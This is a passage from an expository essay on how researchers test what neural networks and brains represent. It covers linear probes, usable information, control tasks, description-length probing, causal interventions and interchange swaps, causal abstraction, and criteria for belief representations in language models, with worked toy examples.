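DiCarlo and Cox report an experiment that applied this test to the inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the object recognition pathway in monkeys. Linear classifiers could identify an object's category within 300 milliseconds from the firing rates of about 200 neurons there, even when the object's position and size varied. More powerful classifiers did not do much better. The same linear classifiers failed on a simulated population of equal size from V1, the first visual area of the cortex. Their success was therefore due to the form in which the inferior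 temporal cortex held the information, not to the classifiers themselves.

This test is applied to whole populations of neurons, and not everyone accepts that this is enough. *Invariant visual object recognition* argues that adding a powerful decoder to a model of the visual system is not sufficient, and that single neurons in the model should respond to an object regardless of viewing angle. DiCarlo and Cox in effect argue that such neurons are unnecessary and may even be a drawback. A population of neurons that each tolerate only some changes in pose can still separate Joe from Sam, and it preserves information about pose that would be lost if every neuron responded identically to all views of Joe.

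### Probes of language models

Neuroscientists were training classifiers on brain activity by the early 2000s, and several research groups began applying the method to artificial networks in 2016 (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021, *Probing artificial neural networks*). In one of the first such studies, object classes became easier to separate linearly from layer to layer of an image-recognition network, much as they do in the visual cortex.

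The standard linear probe for a yes-or-no property computes

$$p(\text{yes} \mid x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

where $x$ is the vector of activations, $w$ is a list of weights, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ turns the weighted sum into a probability. Researchers train only $w$ and $b$ and leave the network itself alone. A property that such a probe predicts well is *linearly decodable* from that layer.

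Suppose a language model encoded the number of planets in a text as a single coordinate, with the value 8 for eight planets. (Real models may well use a less tidy encoding.) Whether there are fewer than nine planets would then be linearly decodable, because one threshold separates 8 and below from 9 and above, but whether the number is even would not be, because even and odd numbers alternate along the coordinate. Both properties follow from the number, but evenness takes more computation to extract, which is the kind of difference Kirsh wanted to capture.

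### Usable information

Information theory might seem to offer a simpler way to measure what a layer has made explicit. Claude Shannon's *mutual information* is the amount by which knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about $Y$ in bits, and $H(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty left after learning $X$. A fair coin flip has one bit of uncertainty, and seeing the result removes all of it.

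But processing can't increase this quantity, because $I(t(X);Y) \le I(X;Y)$ for any function $t$ (the data processing inequality). Each layer of a network computes a function of the layer below, so a later layer never has more Shannon information about a property of the text than the text itself. If every layer gives different texts different activations, every layer has exactly as much as the text. (This applies to all token positions together, since attention can add information to the vector at any single position.) Shannon information therefore can't measure any progress the network makes between its first layer and its last.

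Mutual information doesn't account for limits on the reader's computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao et al., 2020) illustrates this with encrypted messages. An encrypted message has as much Shannon information about an enemy's plans as the original, since unlimited computation could recover the original from it. But anyone who had to predict the enemy's next move would much prefer the original.

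Their remedy is to limit the reader to a class of predictors, $\mathcal{V}$. A predictor $f$ in this class takes an input $x$ and assigns a probability $f[x](y)$ to each possible answer $y$. Its *log loss* is $-\log_2$ of the probability it gave to the correct answer. For example, the loss is two bits for a probability of one quarter, one bit for one half, and zero for certainty. Xu and colleagues define the uncertainty for the whole class as the lowest average loss that any of its predictors can reach or approach:

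$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[x](y)\big]$$

The *usable information* from $X$ to $Y$ is the amount by which this loss falls when the predictors can see $X$:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

The symbol $\varnothing$ stands for no input. The class must allow a predictor to ignore its input, which ensures that usable information is never negative. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information. If it contains only linear predictors of a numerical quantity with a fixed bell-shaped error, usable information equals the $R^2$ of linear regression multiplied by the variance of that quantity.

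Usable information, unlike Shannon's measure, depends on which variable is used to predict the other. An ordinary computer can quickly multiply two large primes but, as far as anyone knows, can't quickly recover them from the product. For predictors with limited time, the primes are therefore much more informative about the product than the product is about them.

Most importantly for neural networks, processing can increase usable information. Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality, while *Data Checklist* (2024) says there is no violation, because transforming an input adds no information and only makes existing information easier to use. Both accept that the inequality holds for Shannon information but not for usable information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) similarly says that a single state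 can have a lot of total information about a property but very little usable information if it encodes the property in a highly non-linear way.

Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information, for which estimates are unreliable when vectors have many dimensions. Xu and colleagues prove that, for a suitably limited class of predictors, the error in estimating usable information has a bound that shrinks as the number of examples grows. A researcher who trains a probe to minimise log loss and then measures its loss on new examples is estimating the usable information in a layer.

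### The exclusive-or example

A small example shows how much the two measures can differ. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent, each equal to $+1$ or $-1$ with probability one half, and let $y = x_1 x_2$. The product is $+1$ when the inputs match and $-1$ when they don't. This is the exclusive-or problem.

Before seeing the inputs, nobody can do better than guess the product, so $H(Y)$ is one bit. The two inputs together determine it, so they have one bit of Shannon information about it. (Either input alone has none.)

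A reader restricted to linear logistic predictors computes the score $s = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + b$ and gives the answer $+1$ the probability $\sigma(s)$. The *margin* is the score multiplied by the correct answer, so it is positive when the score has the same sign as the correct answer.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $y$ | Score $s$ | Margin $y \cdot s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $+1$ | $+1$ | $+1$ | $w_1 + w_2 + b$ | $w_1 + w_2 + b$ |
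| $-1$ | $-1$ | $+1$ | $-w_1 - w_2 + b$ | $-w_1 - w_2 + b$ |
| $+1$ | $-1$ | $-1$ | $w_1 - w_2 + b$ | $-w_1 + w_2 - b$ |
| $-1$ | $+1$ | $-1$ | $-w_1 + w_2 + b$ | $w_1 - w_2 - b$ |

The four margins add up to zero whatever the weights are. The log loss in each case is $\log_2(1 + e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the margin. This function is convex (it curves upwards), so its average over the four cases is at least its value at the average margin, which is $\log_2(1 + e^0) = 1$ bit. A predictor can achieve a loss of one bit by ignoring the inputs and always giving each answer probability 1/2. The inputs therefore don't reduce the loss, and the usable information is zero.

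A linear threshold, which answers $+1$ if the score is positive and $-1$ if it is negative, can't get all four cases right. It would need four positive margins, but the margins still add up to zero. It can get three right, for example by answering $+1$ only when both inputs are $+1$.

A linear reader can be right 75 per cent of the time even when the usable information is zero. The logistic predictor has to turn its score directly into a probability, and it loses at least as much in the fourth case as it gains in the other three. A second reader, given only the threshold's answer and how often each answer is correct, would gain about 0.31 bits, but it adds a step and so belongs to a larger class of predictors. Accuracy and log loss can therefore lead to different conclusions about the same probe, so a researcher needs to say which one a claim about explicitness is based on.

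Suppose a layer now computes the product with two neurons. One outputs $x_1 + x_2$ when that sum is positive, the other outputs $-(x_1 + x_2)$ when it is negative, and each outputs 0 otherwise. Their activations add up to 2 when the inputs match and 0 when they differ, so subtracting 1 gives the product. If the layer writes the product into the stream as a third coordinate, $x_3$, a linear predictor can use $\sigma(w x_3)$. Its loss is $\log_2(1 + e^{-w})$, which is below a hundredth of a bit at $w = 5$ and approaches zero as $w$ grows. The usable information has risen from zero to one bit, while the Shannon information has stayed at one bit.

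Applying the structural conditions leads to a similar conclusion in this case. Before the layer runs, only the two inputs together carry the product, and afterwards a coordinate represents it. A linear probe also imposes a mild structural condition, because it works only if the property varies along some direction in activation space, even if that direction involves thousands of coordinates and no single neuron represents the property.

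### Does the probe do the work?

A probe with one hidden layer could itself compute the product from $x_1$ and $x_2$, so its success would give no reason to think that the network had computed it. Ivanova and colleagues explain that neuroscientists call a similar problem "decoding from the retina". A powerful enough decoder could identify objects from activity in the retina, but that wouldn't show that the retina recognises objects. Causal tests face a related problem. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) warn in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that overly permissive mappings between a network and an algorithm would support too many claims about representation.

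One answer is to measure how well the probe does on a task the network cannot have learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied ELMo, a 2018 language model with an older design than the transformer. They trained probes to identify each word's part of speech, choosing among 45 tags such as singular noun or past-tense verb. For their *control task*, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every context. ELMo could not have learned these tags, so a probe could succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined a probe's *selectivity* as its part-of-speech accuracy minus its control-task accuracy.

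A linear probe on ELMo's first layer scored 97.2 per cent on real parts of speech and 71.2 per cent on random tags, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, so its selectivity was only 4.5. On the real task the two looked equally good, but the larger probe could have achieved much of its score by memorising words. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 at almost no cost in accuracy. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain probes, did not reliably help. (It switches off random units during training.)

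Researchers still use control tasks. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) tracks twelve linguistic properties through the training of two language models and defines linear decodability as selectivity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, also presents selectivity as the way to tell whether high accuracy reflects the network or the probe.

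Tiago Pimentel and colleagues objected in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) that the control task is too unlike real language. Many English words, such as "run", change their part of speech with context, but in the control task each word has only one tag. A program with no parameters to learn could solve most of the control task by looking up each word's tag in the training data and guessing the most common tag for new words.

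A second criticism is that control accuracy, which should reflect only the power of the probe, also depends on how easily a probe can recognise individual words in the network's activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy fell substantially for all three probing methods tested when a random language model replaced the trained one. A layer could therefore become more selective merely because individual words are harder to recognise in its activations, even if parts of speech are no easier to read.

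### Counting the effort

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, try to measure the effort of extraction directly. In their example, Alice and Bob both have the network's activations for a set of words, but only Alice has the correct labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If the labels depend on the activations in a simple way, she can send a simple rule plus a few corrections. A complicated rule takes more bits to send. The total length of the message, called the *description length*, penalises a probe for both its mistakes and its complexity.

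Voita and Titov calculate this length in two ways. In the *variational code*, Alice sends the probe's weights, using fewer bits for weights that don't need to be precise. In the *online code*, she never sends the weights. She sends a small block of labels without compression, both of them train the same probe on it, and she uses that probe to compress the next block. They then retrain on everything sent so far and continue. With $K$ possible labels and blocks ending at items $t_1, t_2, \dots, t_S$, the message length is

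$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_i(\text{block } i+1)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the probe trained on the first $t_i$ items gives to the correct labels. A probe that learns quickly from few examples produces a short message.

They repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment with a large probe with two hidden layers. The lengths below are in thousands of bits and come from the variational code. Sending the training labels uncompressed would take about 5,200 thousand bits.

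| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Length, real tags | Length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (words without context) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones. This makes sense because a random tag depends only on the word, whereas a real one often depends on context that layer 0 lacks. Description length gives a more sensible result than accuracy, since the message for real tags is shorter at every layer. At layer 1, the accuracies differ by less than six points, but the message for random tags is more than five times as long. The online code gave similar results, and the lengths changed little when Voita and Titov varied the size of the probe.

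Selectivity and description length can disagree about which layer is more explicit. With a linear probe, Hewitt and Liang found higher selectivity at layer 2 (31.4, against 26.0 at layer 1), although accuracy was slightly higher at layer 1. Voita and Titov found that the description length for real part-of-speech tags was shorter at layer 1. For anyone who accepts Kirsh's idea, description length seems the better guide, because selectivity also rises when random tags get harder to memorise, which doesn't affect how hard it is to extract the real ones.

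Still, description length measures something slightly different from what Kirsh had in mind. He asked how much computation a creature must do to extract information with the abilities it already has, whereas Voita and Titov measure how much a new probe must learn before it can extract the information. These quantities can differ greatly. Someone who has the key can decrypt a message quickly, even though finding the key could take impractically long. A language model has had all of its training to learn to read its own activations, so it may need almost no computation to extract information that a new probe could extract only after training on many examples.

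### Why a weighted sum?

A researcher who measures usable information still has to choose the class of predictors. Linear probes are the usual choice, for some good reasons. The last step of a language model computes its scores for the next token as weighted sums of the final vector, so a linear probe does almost exactly what that step does. Attention and neurons in earlier layers also begin by taking weighted sums of the residual stream. Ivanova and colleagues give a reason that doesn't depend on which part of the network uses the information. They point out that simple structure is a more interesting discovery than complicated structure, particularly in a network whose own operations are highly non-linear.

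However, a layer's neurons also apply a non-linear function to their weighted sums. Two neurons were enough to solve the exclusive-or problem, so the next layer can compute a product that a linear probe can't extract. Ivanova and colleagues conclude that a linear probe is often not a faithful model of the computation that follows. They note that the same is true of the brain, since many neurons process their inputs non-linearly even before adding them up. A linear probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that later layers can't use the information.

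In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) propose that to measure how much information a component could extract from the state it receives, researchers should use a probe with the same form as that component. Linear probes would then suit a model's final step but not most others.

Pimentel and colleagues applied this principle to attention and syntax. A sentence's *syntax tree* records which word depends on which, so that in "the old dog barked", "old" depends on "dog" and "dog" depends on "barked". They built a probe with the same structure as an attention head. It scores every pair of words by applying one matrix to the vector of the first word and another to the vector of the second, and comparing the results. They trained both matrices from scratch so that the attention weights would pick out the correct tree.

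They estimated that an English sentence contains on average 31.2 bits of information about its syntax tree. In the best layer of BERT, a transformer from 2018, the attention probe extracted 28.0 of these bits, or 90 per cent. In two related models it extracted 82 and 89 per cent. It did much worse on an untrained network of the same design, so training had put the information into a form that attention heads could read. A more restricted probe, which like some earlier probes had to use the same matrix for both words, recovered at most 23 bits in English. Relying on that probe would have made syntax look considerably less explicit than it is for the attention heads that read it.

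This seems the right way to make Kirsh's proposal precise, because it replaces "a given creature" with a given component. But a property then no longer has a single degree of explicitness at a layer, since it might be easy for an attention head to extract and impossible for the final step. The component must also be small. If it were the whole remainder of the network, the probe would have to be equally powerful, and almost everything the model could ever compute from a text would be explicit at the first layer. We have to choose what counts as one step, and a weighted sum is at least a clear and conservative choice that allows comparisons between studies.

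Even a probe matched to a component measures what the component could extract, which may be more than it does extract. Pimentel and colleagues trained their own matrices, but BERT's heads have fixed ones. When they used the attention weights that BERT's own heads compute, no head produced a close match to a syntax tree. Each head might use part of the tree, or the heads might use little of the information available to them.

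## The view that information counts only if later stages use it

A forester can tell a tree's age from its rings, but nothing in the tree counts them. Many philosophers and neuroscientists would therefore deny that the tree represents its own age. They apply the same standard to brains and neural networks. An outside observer may learn a fact from a pattern that correlates with it, but the pattern represents that fact for the system only if some later stage reads the pattern and responds to the information it carries.

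No probe can settle whether this happens, not even one with the same form as the component that comes next.

### Why decoding is not enough

Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, criticise an inference they call the "decoder's dictum". The dictum is that if researchers can decode information from neural activity, they have strong evidence that the activity represents it. The usual defence is that a single neuron can compute roughly a weighted sum, so the brain can extract whatever a linear classifier can. Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear classifiers are "greedy", meaning that they exploit any difference between two conditions, including differences the brain ignores.

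Their best example concerns visual motion. The brain area V5, or MT+, specialises in motion, and most of its cells respond to particular directions. In V1, the first visual area, fewer than half the neurons are sensitive to motion. Yet in one study using fMRI, a scanning method that tracks blood oxygen, classifiers scored 86 per cent on V1 and only 65 per cent on V5. Decoding accuracy alone would wrongly suggest that V1 is the area specialised for motion. The classifiers probably detected a bias in how V1 responds to different directions, which they can do whether or not the brain detects it too.

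Failure to decode information is also unreliable evidence that the information is absent. Recordings from single neurons in macaques show that some brain areas strongly represent whose face the animal is looking at, but classifiers could not identify the face from fMRI scans of the same areas.

Part of this is a measurement problem that doesn't arise with language models. The smallest unit in a typical fMRI scan is a block of tissue more than two millimetres across, containing a great many neurons. But even a model's exact activations aren't enough to determine which patterns the later layers respond to. In a simulation, *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* decoded the binary form of numbers from features of their decimal form. The two notations correspond so regularly that a decoder can translate between them, so successful decoding doesn't show which one the network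 uses.

One way to try to repair the dictum is to check decoded information against behaviour. In one fMRI study, people had to tell shapes apart. Classifiers could decode the shape's category from the lateral occipital cortex only when people answered correctly, but could decode it from earlier visual areas whether or not they did. This suggests that only the information in the lateral occipital cortex guides the answer. Ritchie and colleagues think such results help but are not enough, because an area's information can correlate with the information the brain uses even if the brain doesn't draw on that area. They would prefer researchers to test a psychological model of how people use the activity. For instance, people should categorise an object faster when its activity pattern lies further from the boundary between two categories, and two studies found that they do.

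That is better evidence, but it is still a correlation. With a language model, experimenters can go further and intervene.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) draws the corresponding distinction for artificial networks, between *represented* information, which is everything a decoder could recover from a state, and *computationally implicated* information, which later computations use. (Ritchie and colleagues, by contrast, would not call something represented merely because a decoder can recover it.) The paper adds that an intervention can show that a component matters without showing what it does. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) similarly points out that experimenters can establish that an internal variable has a causal effect without knowing what the variable means.

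### Harding's conditions

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding turns these ideas into tests for language models. She proposes three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property of the input: the activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property.

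A successful probe establishes the information condition. To test the use condition, the experimenter reduces the information, leaves everything else in the activations unchanged, and checks whether the output gets worse in the expected way. Suppose a model has to continue "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. If the model uses the information that the subject is singular, removing it should bring both probabilities close to 50 per cent. If the model instead gives "was" 99 per cent and "were" 1 per cent, the output may be worse, but the model still represents the subject as singular, and the experimenter has probably disturbed something to do with tense.

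This test is hard to carry out properly. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers decode the information, so it is unclear exactly what to remove. Harding proposes training several probes that could plausibly stand in for the later layers, and requiring the intervention to make all of them less certain. The same activations also carry information about many other properties, which the intervention could alter too. To check for this, she would train probes for those properties and confirm that their predictions hardly change. An experimenter can't do this for every possible property, so the evidence for use is always a matter of degree.

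Harding includes misrepresentation because researchers want to explain a model's mistakes as well as its successes. Suppose BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher can change the activations so that the probes classify "waltzes" as a noun. If the researcher is right, BERT should become more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

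*Representation in large language models* (2025) disputes this condition, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing on their own, so a test for representation need not mention error. The experiment is worth doing even if the paper is right, because random damage to a network often makes its answers worse but seldom corrects a particular mistake. A successful correction is therefore strong evidence that the network uses the information.

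A more basic objection is that scientists don't need a definition of representation. Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, compares neuroscientists to someone who finds a computer on a beach and tries to work out how it operates. Treating the voltages as 1s and 0s helps because the finder can then use logic to model the machine's causal structure. Richmond thinks talk of representation in the brain is useful for the same reason, whether or not the brain meets a philosopher's conditions for representation. If he is right, Harding's tests lose little of their value, because they reveal causal structure.

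### Erasing and swapping information

Most experiments of this kind use a *projection*. The experimenter chooses a *subspace*, spanned by one or more directions in activation space, and uses a matrix $P$ that keeps the part of an activation vector $h$ lying in that subspace and discards the rest. For a single direction $u$ of length 1, $P = uu^\top$ and $Ph = (u \cdot h)\,u$.

*Erasure* removes that part:

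$$h' = (I - P)h$$

Here $h$ is the original vector and $I$ is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged. In iterative null space projection, the experimenter trains a linear probe for the property, projects out the directions it relies on, and repeats this with new probes until a linear probe can no longer predict the property. The model then finishes its run from the altered vectors. As a control, some researchers also remove a random subspace of the same size to see how much damage any removal of that size would do.

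An *interchange intervention* replaces the information with its value from another run. The experimenter runs the model on a *base* input and a *source* input, and then changes the base run:

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + P(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})$$

Inside the subspace, the new vector matches the source run. Outside it, the new vector matches the base run.

For example, suppose a network adds three numbers, $a + b + c$, and we hypothesize that it first computes $t = a + b$ and then adds $c$. Suppose also that at some layer it holds $t$ along the direction $u = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $c$ along the perpendicular direction $v = (-0.8, 0.6)$, so that $h = t\,u + c\,v$. Later stages compute the answer as $-0.2h_1 + 1.4h_2$, which equals $t + c$.

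| Run | $t$ | $c$ | Vector $h$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: 3 + 4 + 2 | 7 | 2 | (2.6, 6.8) | 9 |
| Source: 5 + 6 + 1 | 11 | 1 | (5.8, 9.4) | 12 |
| Base with $t$ erased | 0 | 2 | (−1.6, 1.2) | 2 |
| Base with $t$ from the source | 11 | 2 | (5.0, 10.0) | 13 |

For the swap, the difference between the source and base vectors is (3.2, 2.6). Its component along $u$ is $0.6 \times 3.2 + 0.8 \times 2.6 = 4$, so the experimenter adds $4u = (2.4, 3.2)$ to the base vector. The answer becomes 13, which is the source's total of 11 plus the base's 2. Neither run gives 13 by itself, so the network can't have copied the source's answer.

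Swapping only the first coordinate would have given 8.36, and swapping only the second, 12.64. A direction that combines the two coordinates holds the total, but neither coordinate does alone.

Erasure is cruder than a swap: it sets the total to zero, which this network processes like any other number. A real network, however, might never have processed such a value, so its output could go wrong for reasons unrelated to the total. A swap avoids this problem by using a value that the network computes for a real input.

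The simplest swap replaces the whole vector with one from an input that differs only in the property of interest. Harding points out that such pairs of inputs are hard to find outside simple cases, and that the experimenter has to assume the model represented the source input correctly, which may be the very thing in question.

### Testing a whole algorithm

One successful swap could be luck. *Causal abstraction* is a stricter test, in which the experimenter states an algorithm in advance and checks that interventions on the network have the effects that the algorithm predicts. Geiger and colleagues express the requirement as

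$$\tau(\text{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \text{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the network, $\mathcal{H}$ is the algorithm, and $i$ is an intervention on the network. The map $\tau$ translates the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables, and $\omega$ translates the intervention into a change to the algorithm. In the example, $\tau$ computes $t$ as $u \cdot h$ and $c$ as $v \cdot h$. If $i$ is the swap in the last row of the table, $\omega(i)$ is "set $t$ to 11". The network and the algorithm both then give 13.

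The experimenter repeats this with many pairs of inputs and reports how often the network's answer matches the prediction. For some pairs, the swap should not change the answer. If the source is 6 + 1 + 8, its first two numbers also total 7, so the base run should still give 9, even though the source's answer is 15. The predictions would be different under a rival algorithm that added $b$ and $c$ first. Some subspace should then hold their total, which is 6 in the base run, and replacing it with the corresponding total of 7 from 5 + 6 + 1 should give an answer of 10.

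Geiger and colleagues describe a trained network that passed this kind of test. The network saw two pairs of objects and had to answer "yes" if both pairs matched or both were mismatched. The natural algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. The researchers found no groups of neurons that held the intermediate results, but they did find those results after rotating the coordinates of a hidden layer, much as $u$ and $v$ are a rotation of the two coordinates in the example. In experiments like this one, the rotation is itself learned, so researchers need to test it on new inputs in case it fits only the ones they used to find it.

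Even a perfect score does not show that the layer stores the total of $a$ and $b$. If the layer held $a$ and $b$ separately and the experimenter swapped both, the network would add 5, 6 and 2 and give 13, as predicted, and its output would match the prediction for every other pair of inputs too. Yet no stage up to that point would have added $a$ and $b$, so their total would only be derivable. To rule this out, the experimenter can compare the swapped part of the vector for 3 + 4 and for 6 + 1. If it holds only the total, it should be the same for both.

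### When use leaves no trace, and when damage misleads

An intervention can leave the output unchanged even though the network normally uses the information, because the network may have two copies of it or a back-up that takes over when the usual source fails. Hu and colleagues note that after experimenters remove attention heads from a language model, later components partly compensate, to a degree that varies by input.

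They describe an experiment on mice that shows how to deal with this. While a mouse waits to make a planned movement, neurons in both halves of a motor area show activity that predicts the movement. When experimenters briefly silenced one half, its normal activity soon returned. When they silenced both, it had not returned by the end of the wait. Each half could apparently restore the other, which silencing one half alone could not have shown. In a language model, an experimenter can likewise remove every known copy of a piece of information at once. Harding also suggests looking at the model's provisional prediction at each later layer, which may reveal an effect before back-up mechanisms have cancelled it.

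The opposite error is to mistake a disturbance for evidence that the network uses the information. When experimenters temporarily silence a region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird's singing breaks down at once, but if they destroy the same region, the singing suffers for a while and then recovers. Hu and colleagues conclude that sudden silencing upsets the circuits that depend on the region, so the effect of silencing is a poor measure of what the region itself does.

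Iterative null space projection can remove too little or too much. It removes only what linear probes can find, so a non-linear probe can sometimes still recover the property, and perhaps later layers can too. If two properties share directions, erasing one also affects the other, and some overlap is inevitable when a layer carries more properties than it has dimensions. Harding nevertheless thinks the method gives rough evidence of use. That seems fair when the output changes in the way that erasing the property would predict, but less so when the output stays the same.

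### Swaps that open an unused pathway

In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues reported that a swap can be misleading because it can produce exactly the predicted answer by activating a pathway that the network never normally uses.

A second invented network shows how. It also adds three numbers correctly, but its computation bypasses the layer under study. At that layer, the first coordinate always equals $t$, but no later stage uses it. The second coordinate is 0 on every normal run, but a later stage would add twice any nonzero value to the answer. The base run 3 + 4 + 2 therefore has the vector (7, 0), and the source run 5 + 6 + 1 has (11, 0).

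Now the experimenter swaps along the diagonal direction $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. The difference between the runs is (4, 0), and its projection onto the diagonal is (2, 2), so the base vector becomes (9, 2). The normal route still gives 9, and the later stage adds 4, twice the second coordinate, so the answer is 13. The same thing happens for every pair of inputs, so the network would get a perfect score. But swapping the first coordinate alone changes nothing, because no later stage uses it, and swapping the second alone changes nothing, because it is 0 in both runs. The diagonal seems to carry a variable that the network uses only because it combines a coordinate that correlates with the total and one that can affect the answer.

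Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, including Geiger and Icard, replied in 2024. They argued that the 2023 paper's definition of an "illusion" also applies to explanations everyone would want to accept, and that the supposed illusions in real models came from how Makelov's team trained and evaluated its interventions. The first point has some merit, because information in a neural network is often spread over many units, and a direction that carries a variable may well include parts that later stages ignore.

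The toy network still shows that matching answers don't prove normal use. It also suggests checking whether a swap creates activations unlike any that the model normally produces. If it does, the experimenter has reason to distrust the result, however good the score. The vector (9, 2) fails this check because it could never occur on an ordinary run of the toy network, where the second coordinate would have to be 0. The swapped vector (5, 10) in the earlier example passes, since the network would have the same vector for 5 + 6 + 2.

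### Maps that fit anything

The projections so far are linear, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this, and a network might code a variable in a more complicated way. However, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if researchers may use any map between activations and variables, every network fits every algorithm under reasonable assumptions. According to Geiger and colleagues, these assumptions are roughly that the network gets the task right, is large enough for the algorithm to fit, and loses almost no information from layer to layer.

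The adding network shows how this can happen. A powerful enough map could recover $a$, $b$ and $c$ from the activations and compute their total itself, just as an overly powerful probe can compute what it is meant to detect. To "set $t$ to 11", the map could replace the whole vector with the one the network produces for 3 + 8 + 2. Any network that adds correctly would then give 13, whatever steps it takes. The same method would also confirm that the network adds $b$ and $c$ first.

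Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction is not enough without an assumption about how models encode information. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that a network encodes non-linearly, but without that restriction they have no principled way to set a limit on the maps' complexity.

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but keep causal abstraction as a minimal account of what it is to implement an algorithm. They argue that a good explanation must also predict what the system will do with new inputs. If a model uses a general procedure to decide whether a price lies between two others, the same internal variables should work when the prices are in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars. An artificial map fitted to the original examples would probably fail. They report that variables located with linear maps help predict how models behave on such variations.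 It would also make sense to limit these maps, like probes, to the computation that the component reading the state could perform.

How much we miss by insisting on linear maps depends on whether language models use non-linear codes. Some small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences used them, storing each symbol in the direction of a vector and its position in the sequence in the vector's size. A model trained on the board game Othello also seemed to use one, but a later analysis found a linear code for the board. Geiger and colleagues know of no causal variable with a non-linear code in a pretrained large language model.

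*Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (2026) found that a learned non-linear intervention was much better than linear ones at controlling whether a model refused a request. This may mean that the model codes refusal non-linearly, but a more flexible intervention could also work better for other reasons, as the theorem implies. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) found that information about instructions at different layers combines non-linearly. This result is about how a model combines information, so each piece could still have a linear code. For now, linear maps are a reasonable default, though a failed linear swap is weak evidence that a variable is absent.

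### Four conditions for belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2025) combines several of these tests in a proposal about belief. A language model might internally mark sentences as true or false, or as more or less likely, and use those marks to produce text. The paper proposes four conditions that such marks must meet to reasonably count as beliefs, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

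- *Accuracy*: on questions where the model ought to know the answer, the marks should mostly be right. Otherwise they could not help to explain the model's success.
- *Coherence*: the marks should be consistent with one another and should not depend on wording. A model that marks "Paris is in France" as true should mark "Paris is not in France" as false. The marks should also extend to compounds, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".
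- *Uniformity*: a single way of decoding the marks should work for cities, numbers and any other subject. Researchers could then find out what a model believes on questions they can't answer themselves.
- *Use*: the marks should guide the model's output in the way that beliefs would.

Herrmann and Levinstein argue that accuracy and coherence are too weak on their own. In almost any set of sentences whose truth is settled, the true sentences are also the ones that are "true and easy to verify online" and the ones "believed by most Westerners". A representation of either property could therefore be about as accurate and coherent as a representation of truth. Some early truth probes were highly accurate but failed when the test sentences included negations.

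Their accuracy and use conditions correspond closely to Harding's first two. They regard her third as redundant for truth, because anything that marks truth can mark a sentence wrongly. But use is harder to test for truth than for grammar. If an experimenter changes the representation of "people" from plural to singular, the model should start to give "is" a higher probability than "are". It is much less clear what a model should do when an experimenter makes it believe something false. True beliefs are useful for both informing and deceiving people, so the effect depends on what the model is trying to do.

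The proposal requires more than decoding, but it doesn't separate stored beliefs from derived ones. When a model reads "there are fewer than nine planets", it might mark the sentence as true because it has just inferred this from there being eight. The mark could meet all four conditions even if the model hadn't stored that claim beforehand. Coherence even requires the model to judge many such consequences correctly. And if every true sentence gets the same mark, the mark doesn't itself represent anything about planets.

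Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that many accounts of belief don't require internal representations. In decision theory, for example, one can infer people's beliefs from their choices, including the bets they accept. Herrmann and Levinstein look inside language models partly because they think the models' behaviour offers too little evidence of this kind. A model offered a bet can't collect the winnings and may not care about money.

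## The view that belief is a pattern of behaviour, however it is stored

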